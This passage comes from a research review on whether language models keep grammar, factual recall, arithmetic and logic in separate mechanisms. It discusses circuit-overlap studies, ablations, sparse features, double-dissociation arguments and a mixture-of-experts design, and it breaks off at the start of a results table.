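The most informative comparison is between the two trivia tests. The model's score fell 13 points when it had to recall the answer, but only 4 when it could find the answer in an article. It could still read and use information, so what it lost was mainly recall. Accuracy fell most on rare kinds of fact. It dropped by 78% of its original value for the names of companies' chief executives, but hardly changed for countries' largest cities.

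The edit harmed arithmetic as well as recall but largely spared logic, even though Mahowald and colleagues count both mathematics and logic as formal reasoning. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

This fits the view that models calculate with many narrow heuristics, since a neuron that helps with only a few sums would have low average curvature. Merullo and colleagues also acknowledge that the low-curvature directions may contain precise mechanisms for arithmetic rather than anything memorized.

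The evidence that logic survives is weaker than it appears from the scores. Merullo and colleagues give an example in which the edited model correctly evaluates "False or not (True) and False", which the original model got wrong. But the edited model wrongly evaluates "False or not (True)" as true, and reaches the right answer only because it also combines the parts incorrectly.

The evidence on grammar is even more limited, because the study reports no dedicated grammar benchmark. The edited model mostly wrote fluent text and lost only 4 points on adjective order, but its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

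### Whether fragile abilities have their own weights

Recall and arithmetic may simply be easier to damage than logic, wherever the damage falls. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways, including adding random noise, removing layers and pruning weights. On 16 tasks with short answers, abilities failed in nearly the same order under different kinds of random damage (median correlation 0.90). Compression methods, whose changes are chosen more carefully, largely preserved this order within each model (0.875).

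Models remained able to do a task for longer when, before the damage, they gave the right answer a much higher probability than the most likely wrong one. They lost facts with rare answers before those with common answers, and sums became more fragile with each added number. They also kept the ability to choose an answer longer than the ability to write one. Much of this resembles the pattern that Merullo and colleagues found, although Wang and Bagci did not find the same stable order for long answers such as written reasoning.

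Much less targeted removals also impair arithmetic. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing a quarter of the layers from models in three families lowered average accuracy on simple arithmetic to 29%, and that fine-tuning did not fully restore it. So if a model gets worse at arithmetic after some of its weights are removed, that is only weak evidence that those weights are where it does arithmetic.

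General fragility can't easily explain all of the curvature results, however. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, which trains a mask to remove known memorized passages. The two edits damaged the prediction of ordinary text about equally but harmed different abilities:

| Edit | Perplexity on ordinary text | Trivia from memory | Word problems | Adjective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
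| Curvature | 22.8 | −13.2 points | −22.8 | −4.4 |
| BalancedSubnet | 23.6 | −1.4 | −6.5 | −18.4 |

The results for trivia and adjective order have the form of a double dissociation between recalling facts and a grammatical skill. Recall being more fragile would not explain them, because BalancedSubnet did not harm recall more than adjective order. But adjective order is only one test of grammar, and BalancedSubnet sometimes makes the model repeat a single word endlessly, so the low score on that test may not reflect a loss of grammar.

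### Where recall belongs

These studies suggest that recalling facts behaves differently from both grammar and reasoning. Removing facts can leave a model almost as good at predicting ordinary text, and the curvature edit harms recall much more than logic or answering questions from an article. Recall is more like arithmetic, perhaps because both depend on many weights that are each useful in only a few cases. In the circuit study by Hanna and colleagues, the two capital-city tasks likewise grouped with neither the grammar tasks nor the other functional tasks.

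There is better evidence that models separate recall from reasoning over given information than that they separate recall from grammar. To test the separation of recall and grammar properly, researchers would need to run a benchmark such as BLiMP on a model before and after removing facts, with random damage of equal strength as a control. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes replacing the names of people, places and events with placeholders before training begins. Testing such a model could show whether grammar can develop without knowledge of named things, but not whether ordinary models separate the two.

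## How far the choice of unit, threshold and method decides the result

The two largest comparisons of formal and functional competence had different results. Hanna and colleagues compared edges and found that grammar circuits share barely more of them with each other than with reasoning circuits. Han and colleagues compared MLP neurons and found that language tasks overlap about ten times as much with each other as with reasoning tasks.

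Some of this disagreement probably comes from the methods rather than the models. The best evidence is from Li and Subramani, who analyzed the same tasks in the same models with both large and small units and got opposite results. None of their six tasks tests grammar, so their study is evidence about how circuit-finding works, not about formal competence.

### Consistency and specificity

Because a circuit can be necessary for a task and still describe it poorly, Li and Subramani propose two further criteria. A circuit is *consistent* if mostly the same units matter in every example of the task. It is *specific* if removing it harms performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit would.

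The six tasks are two-digit addition, true/false expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the Mary and John task, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. The models are Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3-4B. For each task and model, Li and Subramani followed these steps:

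1. Score every unit on one example and keep the top 10%.
2. Repeat this for 1,000 examples. The task's circuit consists of the units that made the top 10% in at least half of them.
3. Calculate *reuse*, the share of an example's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, and average it over the examples.
4. Set the task's circuit to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new examples of every task.

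In Llama-3.2 3B, the top 10% contains 70 components. If 62 of them belong to the task's circuit, reuse for that example is 62/70, or 89%.

The next table gives the results for EAP-IG and relevance patching. As before, the specificity gap compares removing a task's own circuit with removing other tasks' circuits, and necessity compares removing that same circuit with removing random units.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
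|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

In component circuits, nearly the same components matter in every example of a task, but removing another task's circuit does about as much damage as removing the task's own. In neuron circuits, removing a task's own neurons hurts it far more than removing another task's, but the neurons that recur across examples make up only about 4% of what matters in a typical example.

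The 10% cutoff makes high overlap between component circuits hard to avoid. Gemma-2 2B has 208 attention heads and only 26 MLP blocks, but EAP-IG gives the blocks very high scores. The circuit for a typical example contains 24 components, of which 20 to 24 are MLP blocks, depending on the task. Two circuits that each contain 24 of the 26 blocks must share at least 22, which gives an IoU of at least 0.85. In the Gemma models, true/false expressions and the Mary and John task had identical circuits.

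The other models have more attention heads, but the average EAP-IG circuit still contained at least 60% of the model's MLP blocks on every task. A model that has lost most of its MLP blocks can hardly do anything, so it makes little difference which task's circuit the researchers remove. The near-zero gap is therefore good evidence that component circuits of this size cannot isolate a task, but weak evidence that the tasks have no mechanisms of their own.

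The results for addition support this reading. Li and Subramani kept only the components that appeared in every example's circuit, then split each pair of circuits into shared components and components exclusive to one circuit. When the components exclusive to addition were removed, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks. Addition was also the task whose circuit became specific in most models when the cutoff was 1% instead of 10%. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the task they belonged to, or more.

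The method may not be at fault for the low reuse of neurons. If a model adds with many narrow heuristics, as Nikankin and colleagues found, it would use different neurons for different sums even though it is doing the same kind of thing each time.

### Why the neuron and component studies disagree

The studies differ in much more than the size of their units.

| | Hanna and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Li and Subramani |
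|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Edges; components; single dimensions of a component's output | Hidden MLP neurons | Components; hidden MLP neurons |
| Circuit size | 0.4–4.8% of edges; 14–37% of components; 12–40% of dimensions | 0.1% of neurons | 8–10% of components; about 1% of neurons in Gemma-2 2B |
| Selection rule | Smallest set with at least 85% faithfulness | Highest positive scores, summed over all examples | In the top 10% for at least half of the examples |
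| Test of shared use | Run a task on another task's circuit | Give another task's neurons their values from the corrupted input | Set another task's circuit to zero |
| Models | Five base models, 2–8 billion parameters | Six instruction-tuned models, 24–123 billion | Five base and instruction-tuned models, 2.6–4 billion |
| Tasks | 5 formal, 5 functional | 8 language, 38 reasoning | 6, none on grammar |

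Hanna and colleagues use "neuron" to mean an output dimension of an MLP block, while Han and colleagues study the hidden neurons inside the block. In Gemma-2 2B, each MLP block has 9,216 hidden neurons and 2,304 output dimensions, and each output dimension is a weighted sum of all the hidden neurons' activations. If one hidden neuron responds to plural subjects and another to large sums in arithmetic, the same output dimension can carry both signals. Two tasks can therefore share many output dimensions while using different hidden neurons.

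The sets also differ greatly in size. Hanna and colleagues needed at least 12% of the output dimensions to reach 85% faithfulness, a share more than 100 times as large as the 0.1% of neurons that Han and colleagues selected. In both studies that tried several sizes, larger sets looked less separate. When Li and Subramani raised the cutoff from 10% to 30%, the specificity gap for EAP-IG's neuron circuits fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. Han and colleagues also found weaker separation between domains as they selected more neurons.

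The two cutoffs favor different results, and neither is the right one. A set large enough to do the task includes components that many tasks need, which tends to hide a separation. Keeping only the highest-scoring neurons leaves out most of those shared components, so it tends to reveal one. Han and colleagues did not require their neurons to be able to do the task without the rest of the model, so their result covers only the most task-relevant neurons, not everything a model uses to produce a grammatical sentence.

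The unit also determines how much overlap to expect between any two tasks. Except for two science question sets, which overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56, Li and Subramani found a neuron-level IoU of at most 0.19 for every pair of tasks in every model, and usually close to zero. A grammar task and a reasoning task should therefore overlap little at the neuron level, as almost any two tasks would, whether or not models have a language system. High overlap between them at the component level would also be unsurprising.

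The informative comparison is between pairs of tasks within one study. Han and colleagues still have a real result in that comparison, because their language tasks overlap much more with each other than with reasoning tasks. But that result depends on the language tasks differing enough from each other, and five of the eight involve singular and plural. In Li and Subramani's study, two closely related science-question tasks overlap strongly, although most other tasks do not.

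Han and colleagues also left out attention heads. If grammar and reasoning rely on the same heads to bring information forward from earlier words, a study of MLP neurons can't detect that overlap. Hanna and colleagues included the heads, so they had more chances to find overlap.

Another apparent conflict comes from how the studies tested circuits rather than which units they used. Li and Subramani found that component circuits are not specific, but Hanna and colleagues found that component circuits for grammar perform better on other grammar tasks than on functional ones. Li and Subramani set components to zero, which also removes computation that every task needs. Hanna and colleagues instead replaced component values with those from a corrupted sentence. This preserves the shared computation, so their test can detect differences between tasks that depend on it.

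Model size is a less likely explanation for the disagreement, though the studies don't rule it out. Li and Subramani found neurons specific to one task in models smaller than most of those Hanna and colleagues used. However, a model can have such neurons without being divided into domains. Nobody seems to have run the same grammar and reasoning tasks through both procedures in one model, which would be the simplest way to find out how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

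### When a shared part means a shared algorithm

Two tasks may share a component because the model solves them in the same way, or because nearly every task needs that component. Overlap alone can't distinguish these explanations.

In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues found a 78% overlap between the attention heads used for the Mary and John task and those used for the colored objects task, which is one of the better cases for a shared algorithm. They traced only the connections between attention heads, so the overlap can't come from the MLP blocks that dominate component circuits elsewhere. Circuits in this model also don't always overlap this much, since only three of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit were in the Mary and John circuit and only four were in the colored objects circuit.

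Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the heads also work together in the same way in both tasks. In the Mary and John task, three "inhibition" heads make later heads less likely to copy the repeated name. In the colored objects task, the same three heads are active but spread their attention over all the colors, and the model gets only 49.6% of the questions right. The researchers forced these heads to attend to the two wrong colors in each question. They did the same with a fourth head, which lowers the score of whatever word it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, or to 81.5% when they changed only the three inhibition heads.

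The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than the change in the later heads, because the researchers had effectively marked the wrong colors for the model. The later heads, which copy the answer, attended less to the wrong colors (by 8.7 percentage points on average) and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. Both changes are expected from the circuit for Mary and John, so the connection between the two groups of heads seems to work the same way for names and colors.

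Other shared heads provide much weaker evidence. One head copies names in the Mary and John task and colors in the colored objects task, and it also helps produce the capital after "The capital of France is". This overlap suggests that the tasks share a step, extracting something from an earlier word, but not that the model recalls a capital the same way it works out who received the milk.

Li and Subramani looked for general-purpose components in Llama-3.2 3B. The EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head directed 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the task. Another attended mostly to the words of the prompt, especially those relevant to the task, such as digits in sums and names in the Mary and John task. A head like that would probably appear in circuits for both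 grammar and reasoning, but we would learn little from this about how the model does either. Li and Subramani did not work out what the 14 MLP blocks do.

### Superposition and sparse features

A part can also appear in two circuits without doing any operation that both tasks use. Li and Subramani point to *superposition*, which Elhage and colleagues studied in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network can represent more features (properties of the input, such as "the subject is plural") than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own unit.

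With two dimensions, for example, a network can represent three features by spacing their directions evenly around a circle:

feature A = (1, 0), feature B = (−0.5, 0.87), feature C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To detect feature A, a later part of the network takes the dot product of the current activation and A's direction. The result is 1 when A is present and −0.5 when only B or only C is present. If the network discards negative values, it can distinguish A from B and C, as long as the features rarely occur together.

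The first dimension is nonzero for all three features. If A matters for agreement and B for arithmetic, both tasks depend on that dimension, so setting it to zero harms both. A circuit study would count it as shared even though the two tasks use different information. A whole attention head or MLP block handles many dimensions at once, so accidental sharing is even more likely there. Superposition could therefore hide a separation between formal and functional competence, but that possibility isn't evidence that the separation exists.

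If accidental sharing is the main problem, features should make better units than components or neurons. Researchers try to recover features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds a model's activations from only a few of them at a time. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on the same six tasks using existing autoencoders for Gemma-2 2B, which have about 16,000 features for each of the model's 26 layers.

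| Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG | Components | Neurons | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reuse | 91–100%, depending on the task | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Specificity gap (share of original accuracy) | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Average number of units in a circuit | about 24 | 2,242 | 226 |

Features were about as specific as neurons and formed circuits a tenth of the size, but they were not much more consistent. Most of the gain in consistency came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Li and Subramani also tried autoencoders with four times as many features on three tasks and got similar results.

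The Mary and John task shows why low consistency matters. Removing the 256 features that its examples had in common left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, making that name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the name vary between examples. A circuit averaged over many examples can therefore omit the units that determine the answer. The same could happen with a grammar task, where the common units might reflect the form of the test sentences rather than the rule being tested.

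The feature results are preliminary because they come from one small model and the autoencoders don't explain all of its activity. The unexplained share of the variance ranges from 6% in the first layer to 53% in a late one. The researchers left this part unchanged during ablation, so the model could still use any information it contained. The results make it less likely that features alone will solve the problem, but better autoencoders might do more.

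### Several circuits for one task

The component circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching find for the same task overlap less than the circuits EAP-IG finds for two different tasks. The two methods' scores for components on the same example were also only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.36. These results make it doubtful that each task has only one circuit to find, although phrases such as "the agreement circuit" imply that it does.

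The two methods disagree partly because relevance patching found worse component circuits. Removing them did little more damage than removing random components (a necessity of 0.11, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG). If one method misses the components that matter, the disagreement doesn't show that the model has two circuits.

This explanation doesn't work for neurons. The two methods' neuron circuits overlapped by only 0.16, yet removing either did about equal damage, with necessities of 0.49 and 0.50. Removing the small group of neurons that the circuits share might cause most of the damage. If not, more neurons matter to a task than either method selects, and each method selects a different sample of them. The masks that Bayazit and colleagues trained to remove the same facts also had few weights in common.

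Li and Subramani cite *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) as showing that the standard scores researchers use to accept a circuit can also be fragile. A faithfulness of 85% therefore applies only to one circuit under one kind of ablation, and a quite different circuit might have scored equally well.

In comparisons of formal and functional competence, this matters most when the circuits overlap little. Suppose a model has two routes for handling singular and plural. If the search happens to pick one route for agreement and the other for the wug test, the two circuits will barely overlap, although the model could use either route for both. The low overlap that Hanna and colleagues found among grammar circuits may be partly due to choices like this.

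A useful baseline would be the overlap between two circuits found for the same task using separate sets of examples. Kryvosheieva and colleagues made this comparison with their localizer and found most of the same units both times. An overlap of 0.15 between the circuits for agreement and the wug test would look substantial if two circuits for agreement overlapped by only 0.3, but small if they overlapped by 0.9.

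### Answers longer than one token

Nearly all of this evidence comes from answers that are one token or a few tokens long, which suit the methods best. The metric compares the right answer with a wrong one at a single position. Patching needs clean and corrupted inputs that match token by token, so Han and colleagues discarded any pair whose two versions had different lengths. Hanna and colleagues ran their bare arithmetic task only in Llama-3, because it treats a number of up to three digits as one token, while Gemma-2 splits it into digits.

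Models now solve difficult problems by writing out many steps before they answer, which is much harder to study with the same tools. A solution can be worded in many acceptable ways, so there is no single correct token to score. The clean and corrupted versions would also soon differ in wording and length, so they could no longer be aligned. Li and Subramani acknowledge that their tasks include no multi-step problems or free writing, and that consistency and specificity may differ on those tasks.

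Written reasoning could change the relationship between formal and functional competence, because every token a model writes becomes input for the next one. The mechanisms for grammar help put an intermediate result into words, and the mechanisms for reasoning then have to use those words. The two could therefore be quite separate when the model produces a single token and still depend on each other over a whole solution.

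Small effects can also accumulate. Suppose ablating the language neurons makes a model write a seriously wrong token 1% of the time. The damage would barely show on a one-token test, but in a solution of 300 tokens, the chance of avoiding every such error would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But a model might correct many of its errors, or reason well despite them, as Qwen2.5-32B did in its one ungrammatical answer about rubber bands.

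Elhelo and colleagues found that masks that removed facts about landmarks did less harm when the model could reason in writing before it answered. Tests based on a single token may therefore exaggerate some losses and miss others.

One practical step would be to stop a model's written solution at many points and treat each next token as a separate task. Grammar largely determines some of these tokens, such as "are" after "so the remaining apples", while others depend on the problem, such as the number after an equals sign. Comparing circuits for the two kinds of token within the same solution would keep the topic and most of the vocabulary constant, which none of the present studies does. This comparison would still miss how a model decides which step to take next, since that choice can affect a whole sentence rather than any one token.

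## What separation or overlap implies about modularity

Some parts of a language model matter more for grammar than for arithmetic, although the division looks sharper with some methods than with others. Whether this makes the model *modular* depends on the definition, because researchers use the word for claims that need quite different evidence.

| Sense of "modular" | What it would mean for grammar |
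|---|---|
| Specialization | Some units matter more to grammar than to other abilities |
| Structure | Grammar units have strong connections to each other and weak ones to the rest of the model |
| Encapsulation | The grammar system works without access to what the rest of the model knows |

Encapsulation comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who made it central to his 1983 account of mental modules. The usual example is an optical illusion in which two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them, apparently because vision can't use that knowledge. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, notes that Fodor's modules are also innate and hard-wired, while the psychologist Max Coltheart's definition requires none of these properties. A module that emerges in a language model during training can't be innate, so it could only partly match Fodor's definition.

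Circuit overlap, cross-task faithfulness and ablation provide evidence about specialization. Ablation is the most direct because it shows whether damaging some units harms one ability more than another.

None of these measures tests structure. Every component of a transformer can feed every later one, so any structure would have to lie in how strong the connections are. Researchers would need to check whether grammar units influence each other more than they influence the units for reasoning. Even a cluster of strongly connected units might not correspond to any particular ability, as Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) point out in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*

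Encapsulation is harder to assess. A faithful circuit does its task without clean information from the rest of the model, but this is weak evidence of encapsulation. The rest of the model still runs on a corrupted sentence that usually differs from the clean one by only a word or so, so it gives the circuit nearly all the same information. A better test would keep the sentence the same, change the story before it, and check whether the grammar circuit responds differently. It may well do so, because grammar sometimes depends on knowledge. In "she hit the man with the umbrella", for example, only the context shows whether the man has the umbrella.

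### From double dissociation to modules

The best-known argument for modules starts from double dissociation. If a patient can't understand sentences but can still subtract, that alone is weak evidence for separate systems, because subtraction might be easier, and a damaged all-purpose system would lose the harder ability first.

A second patient, who has trouble with subtraction but not grammar, seems to rule out the explanation that both abilities rely on a shared system and grammar relies on it more heavily. If that were true, Chater and Ganis (1991) explain, any damage severe enough to impair subtraction should impair grammar even more. The obvious alternative is that the two abilities depend on different parts, and each patient has lost a different one. Chater and Ganis also argue that cases this clear may be the exception.

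Bullinaria notes that the argument can fail if two abilities depend on the same system but decline at different rates as damage increases. For example, a patient with light damage might score 90% on subtraction and 70% on grammar, while one with heavy damage scores 20% and 50%. Each patient does better on a different task, but the first outscores the second on both, so a single system could explain the results. Researchers can rule this out only if each patient outperforms the other on one task.

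The ablations in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by Han and colleagues, pass this stricter test. Ablating language neurons reduces performance on language tasks far more than ablating formal reasoning neurons does, and the reverse is true for formal reasoning tasks.

But even a double dissociation that passes can be misleading, as Plaut (1995) showed in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*. One patient with reading problems, CAV, could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones. Another, PW, could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Each did better than the other on one kind of word, so it would be natural to infer separate systems for abstract and concrete words.

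Plaut examined a neural network that had no such systems. It had learned to turn the spellings of 40 words into their meanings, and those meanings into pronunciations. Groups of "clean-up" units helped it settle on the exact meaning and sound of a word. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, but all the words passed through the same network.

Removing connections between the spelling units and the next layer mainly harmed abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly harmed concrete words. Bullinaria explains that abstract words, which have fewer features, relied less on the clean-up units and more on the direct connections.

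The dissociation revealed two parts of the network with different functions. One helps turn spelling into meaning, and the other makes the meaning more exact. Abstract and concrete words each use both parts, so it would be wrong to call one part the "abstract word module" and the other the "concrete word module".

Two edits to a language model can harm different abilities without showing that each ability has its own circuit. For example, Merullo and colleagues found that removing low-curvature weights harmed recall of facts more than adjective order, while another edit harmed adjective order more. The first edit removes weights that matter to few texts. The two edits may therefore separate rarely used weights from widely used ones, rather than knowledge from grammar.

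### The defense of the inference

Bullinaria accepts Plaut's results but thinks the disagreement is mostly about whether to call the two damaged places "modules". Bullinaria and Nick Chater had earlier trained networks on both regular items, which follow a common rule, and irregular ones, then damaged the networks by removing random units or connections, shrinking all the weights, or adding noise. The damage nearly always impaired performance on irregular items more than on regular ones. The opposite pattern did not appear in large networks whose units all shared the work, so those networks showed no double dissociation.

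Some older models seemed to show double dissociations without modules. Bullinaria argues that these networks were so small that single units acted as modules, and that the dissociations disappear in larger networks. Avoiding them can take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires.

This problem can also affect language models, even though they are much larger, because a large model can still depend more on some units than on others. Zhang and colleagues severely impaired a model with 13 billion parameters by resetting a single parameter.

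Bullinaria also describes an exception. Common items survive damage better than rare ones, and this can outweigh the advantage of regular items. A network without modules can then show a genuine double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones, even if the damage affects the whole network. Grammar and arithmetic probably differ in both regularity and frequency, and training data contains far more verbs that agree with their subjects than three-digit sums. This confound is a bigger problem for studies that damage a whole model than for those that target particular neurons.

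Double dissociation therefore seems to be reasonable but not conclusive evidence for separate parts. Separate parts are often the best explanation, especially when the effect appears in many models and tasks. Model studies have an advantage over patient studies here because researchers can damage the same model thousands of times. Plaut found enough variation between equally severe lesions to raise doubts about conclusions from single patients.

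Chater argues that two abilities can dissociate even if their mechanisms overlap almost completely. If grammar and arithmetic shared 98% of their machinery and each had 1% of its own, damaging each of those small parts separately would still produce a double dissociation. Han and colleagues' main results come from only 0.1% of a model's neurons per task, so the tasks could still share many of the other neurons.

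### Specialization without reuse

Csordás and colleagues argue that a useful modular network should *specialize*, using different parts for very different functions, and *reuse* its parts, using the same part whenever it performs the same function. For example, a network that calculates both a × b and (c + d) × e would ideally multiply with the same weights in both cases. What it learned about multiplication from one expression would then help with the other.

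They tested for these properties by training small networks, freezing the weights, and then training a mask to find the weights needed for one function. In the first experiment, networks learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers using the same inputs and outputs. The networks specialized to some extent, and the two operations shared fewer weights in the middle layers than near the input and output. With only its addition weights left, one type of network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication.

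The overlap was low partly because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication had used every addition weight, the IoU would have been only about 0.26.

The second experiment tested reuse. Networks had to calculate both a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each pair of numbers. The operation was identical, so a network could have learned addition once and used it for both pairs. Csordás and colleagues then removed the weights needed for one pair and tested the networks on both.

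| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | Those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | Those for c + d | 99% | 2% |

Csordás and colleagues found that the networks had learned addition twice, in different weights, with an almost perfect double dissociation between the two copies. They conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are similar. So even complete separation between two tasks doesn't show that they require different abilities.

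These were small networks with artificial tasks. Language models use the same input and output units for everything, which should encourage them to share circuits across tasks, but the evidence on reuse is mixed. Kisako and colleagues found that the circuits for sums in digits and sums in words could largely replace each other, which suggests that models reuse circuits for calculation. But Elhelo and colleagues could remove a fact in one question format and leave it nearly intact in another. Circuits for different grammar tasks also do poorly on each other's tasks, although these tasks differ more than the two forms of addition do.

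Reuse of components may decline during training. Li and Subramani tracked a small language model, OLMo-2 1B, and found that different examples of the same task shared the most components within the first 32 billion training tokens, and fewer after that. The model performed close to chance on these tasks for most of its training, so this is weak evidence about how a capable model develops.

Reuse matters because it would help a model handle new combinations of familiar things. Csordás and colleagues also studied networks, including transformers, that learned to carry out short written commands. The networks developed extra weights for particular combinations of commands, even though those combinations followed the same rules as the rest. A model could have completely separate parts for grammar and reasoning and still generalize badly because it doesn't reuse the same weights across combinations.

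### Whether overlap refutes modules

Neither separation nor overlap is enough to establish whether a model has modules. Two specialized systems can overlap because they share a stage that prepares their input or turns their results into words. The addition and multiplication networks, for example, shared most of their weights near the input and output.

Language models may have a similar arrangement. Han and colleagues found that the most important neurons for all four of their domains lay mainly in the middle and late layers, where each domain had a largely distinct set. Only language neurons were also common in the early layers. The researchers suggest that the model first extracts the meaning of the text and that reasoning systems then use the result.

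A shared first stage can't explain all the overlap in the circuit studies, because Hanna and colleagues found shared edges at every depth. Some of those edges may belong to general-purpose parts such as the MLP blocks. Li and Subramani found that MLP blocks made up only about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2 3B but as much as 41% of a circuit.

Sharing a unit also doesn't mean sharing a computation. Csordás and colleagues compare units to wires, because the weights do the actual work.

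Overlap would be much better evidence against separate systems if the shared parts did the same thing in both tasks, were not needed for unrelated tasks, and hurt performance on both tasks by similar amounts when removed. The attention heads that Merullo and colleagues found in both the Mary and John task and the colored objects task come close to meeting these conditions. Nobody seems to have found anything comparable for a grammar task and a reasoning task, but few researchers have looked.

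### Why a model might separate its abilities

If the separation is real, something must cause it. Han and colleagues consider several explanations, including one that applies only to brains.

The brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. It can save energy by keeping most of its neurons quiet at any time, and giving each kind of task its own neurons is one way to do so. Language models' training objective, however, doesn't penalize the number of active neurons. Saving energy therefore can't be necessary for specialization, although it may still contribute to it in brains.

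Han and colleagues instead favor the explanation that separate neurons prevent interference. A model may have to represent several things at once, and those representations could get mixed up if they shared neurons. Interference can also occur during learning, when a weight change that improves one ability worsens another.

Bullinaria gives an example of interference in learning. In a network that was learning to pronounce written words, extra practice on "pint" made its pronunciation of "tint" worse, because the words look alike but have different vowel sounds. Practice on "dint" helped, and practice on "comb" had little effect.

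The result for "comb" fits the explanation poorly. It suggests that unrelated items may interfere very little even in a fully shared network. Interference is worst between similar inputs that need different outputs, and a sentence about actresses is not similar to an equation. The need to avoid interference might therefore separate tasks within a domain at least as much as it separates whole domains. The explanation is more plausible for text that requires several abilities at once, such as a word problem, where the model has to handle the grammar and the quantities together.

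Han and colleagues argue that when training text demands several kinds of computation at once, it creates pressure to keep those computations separate. To predict the end of a detective novel, for example, a model may need to eliminate suspects by logic, work out their motives and judge whether a bullet could have come through the window, all while following the grammar.

A model might also develop separate neurons for computer code, algebra and gossip because they often occur in separate documents and rarely appear together. To find out whether this matters more than interference in mixed text, researchers could train two models on the same kinds of material, one with the domains mixed within documents and one with them kept apart. If interference is the main cause, the model trained on mixed documents should separate its abilities more.

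### What models can show about brains

Han and colleagues compare brains and language models to bats and whales, which evolved echolocation independently. When the same trait appears in unrelated systems, it is probably a good solution to a problem they share. Han and colleagues therefore suggest that modularity may be a general principle of intelligent systems.

The argument is somewhat persuasive, because training a model is very different from evolving a brain. Han and colleagues cite another artificial example, image networks that learned to recognize both faces and objects and developed largely separate parts for the two.

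But brains and language models are less independent than bats and whales. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people with modular brains may write in ways that reflect those modules. The six models in the study are also all transformers with broadly similar training, so they provide much less evidence than six independent tests would.

The model's language neurons resemble the brain's language areas only in being specialized. The brain's language areas are patches of tissue in roughly the same place in most people, whereas the model's language neurons are scattered among neurons for other domains in the same layers. Related neurons are close together in the brain for reasons that don't apply to a transformer, such as the extra tissue and energy that long connections require.

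Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine the wider problem of drawing conclusions about the brain from models that behave like people or predict brain activity. Two systems can produce the same behavior in different ways, so a match doesn't establish a shared mechanism. Nor does it establish a shared cause, since models may specialize to avoid interference while brains specialize mainly to save energy.

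Models provide firmer evidence when they show what is possible. A single network that specializes without an energy budget is enough to refute the claim that specialization requires one. Models can also suggest experiments. Han and colleagues propose using them to predict which brain network a new task will engage, then testing the prediction in a scanner. Models could also help researchers study how the language system passes information to the systems for reasoning, which is very hard to study in people.

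### Whether separation makes a model better

Mahowald and colleagues think models would benefit from separate mechanisms. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues tested this in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025; presented at ICLR 2026) by building the separation into models and checking whether they improved.

They started with ordinary pretrained models and made four copies of every layer, called *experts*. The experts correspond to brain networks for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. At each layer, a small network called a *router* sends each token to one expert. The model therefore has many more parameters than before but uses about the same number for each token. Training had three stages:

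1. Train the experts on 3,055 worked answers, in which another AI model, GPT-4o, had assigned each phrase to an expert.
2. Freeze the experts and train the router on the same answers.
3. Train everything together on 939,000 ordinary examples, with no labels to say which expert should handle what.

The experts kept their roles throughout the last stage. Tokens mostly went to the language expert in the early layers and to more specialized experts later, although nothing in the training required this order. This order resembles the arrangement Han and colleagues found in ordinary models.

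Removing the logic expert greatly reduced performance on mathematics, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. Removing the language expert harmed performance on nearly every task, as expected if the other experts depend on it to process the question. But, as in the localizer studies, we can't tell whether a model can still reason if it can't read the question. The benchmarks also include no dedicated test of grammar, so we can't tell from them whether grammar survives the loss of the logic expert.

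AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the design with two controls trained on the same data, an ordinary model and a model whose four experts per layer had no assigned roles. The table gives accuracy on grade-school word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (Minerva Math), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and varied, difficult reasoning tasks (BBH).

| Starting model | Design | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MMLU | BBH |
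|---|---|---|---|---|---|
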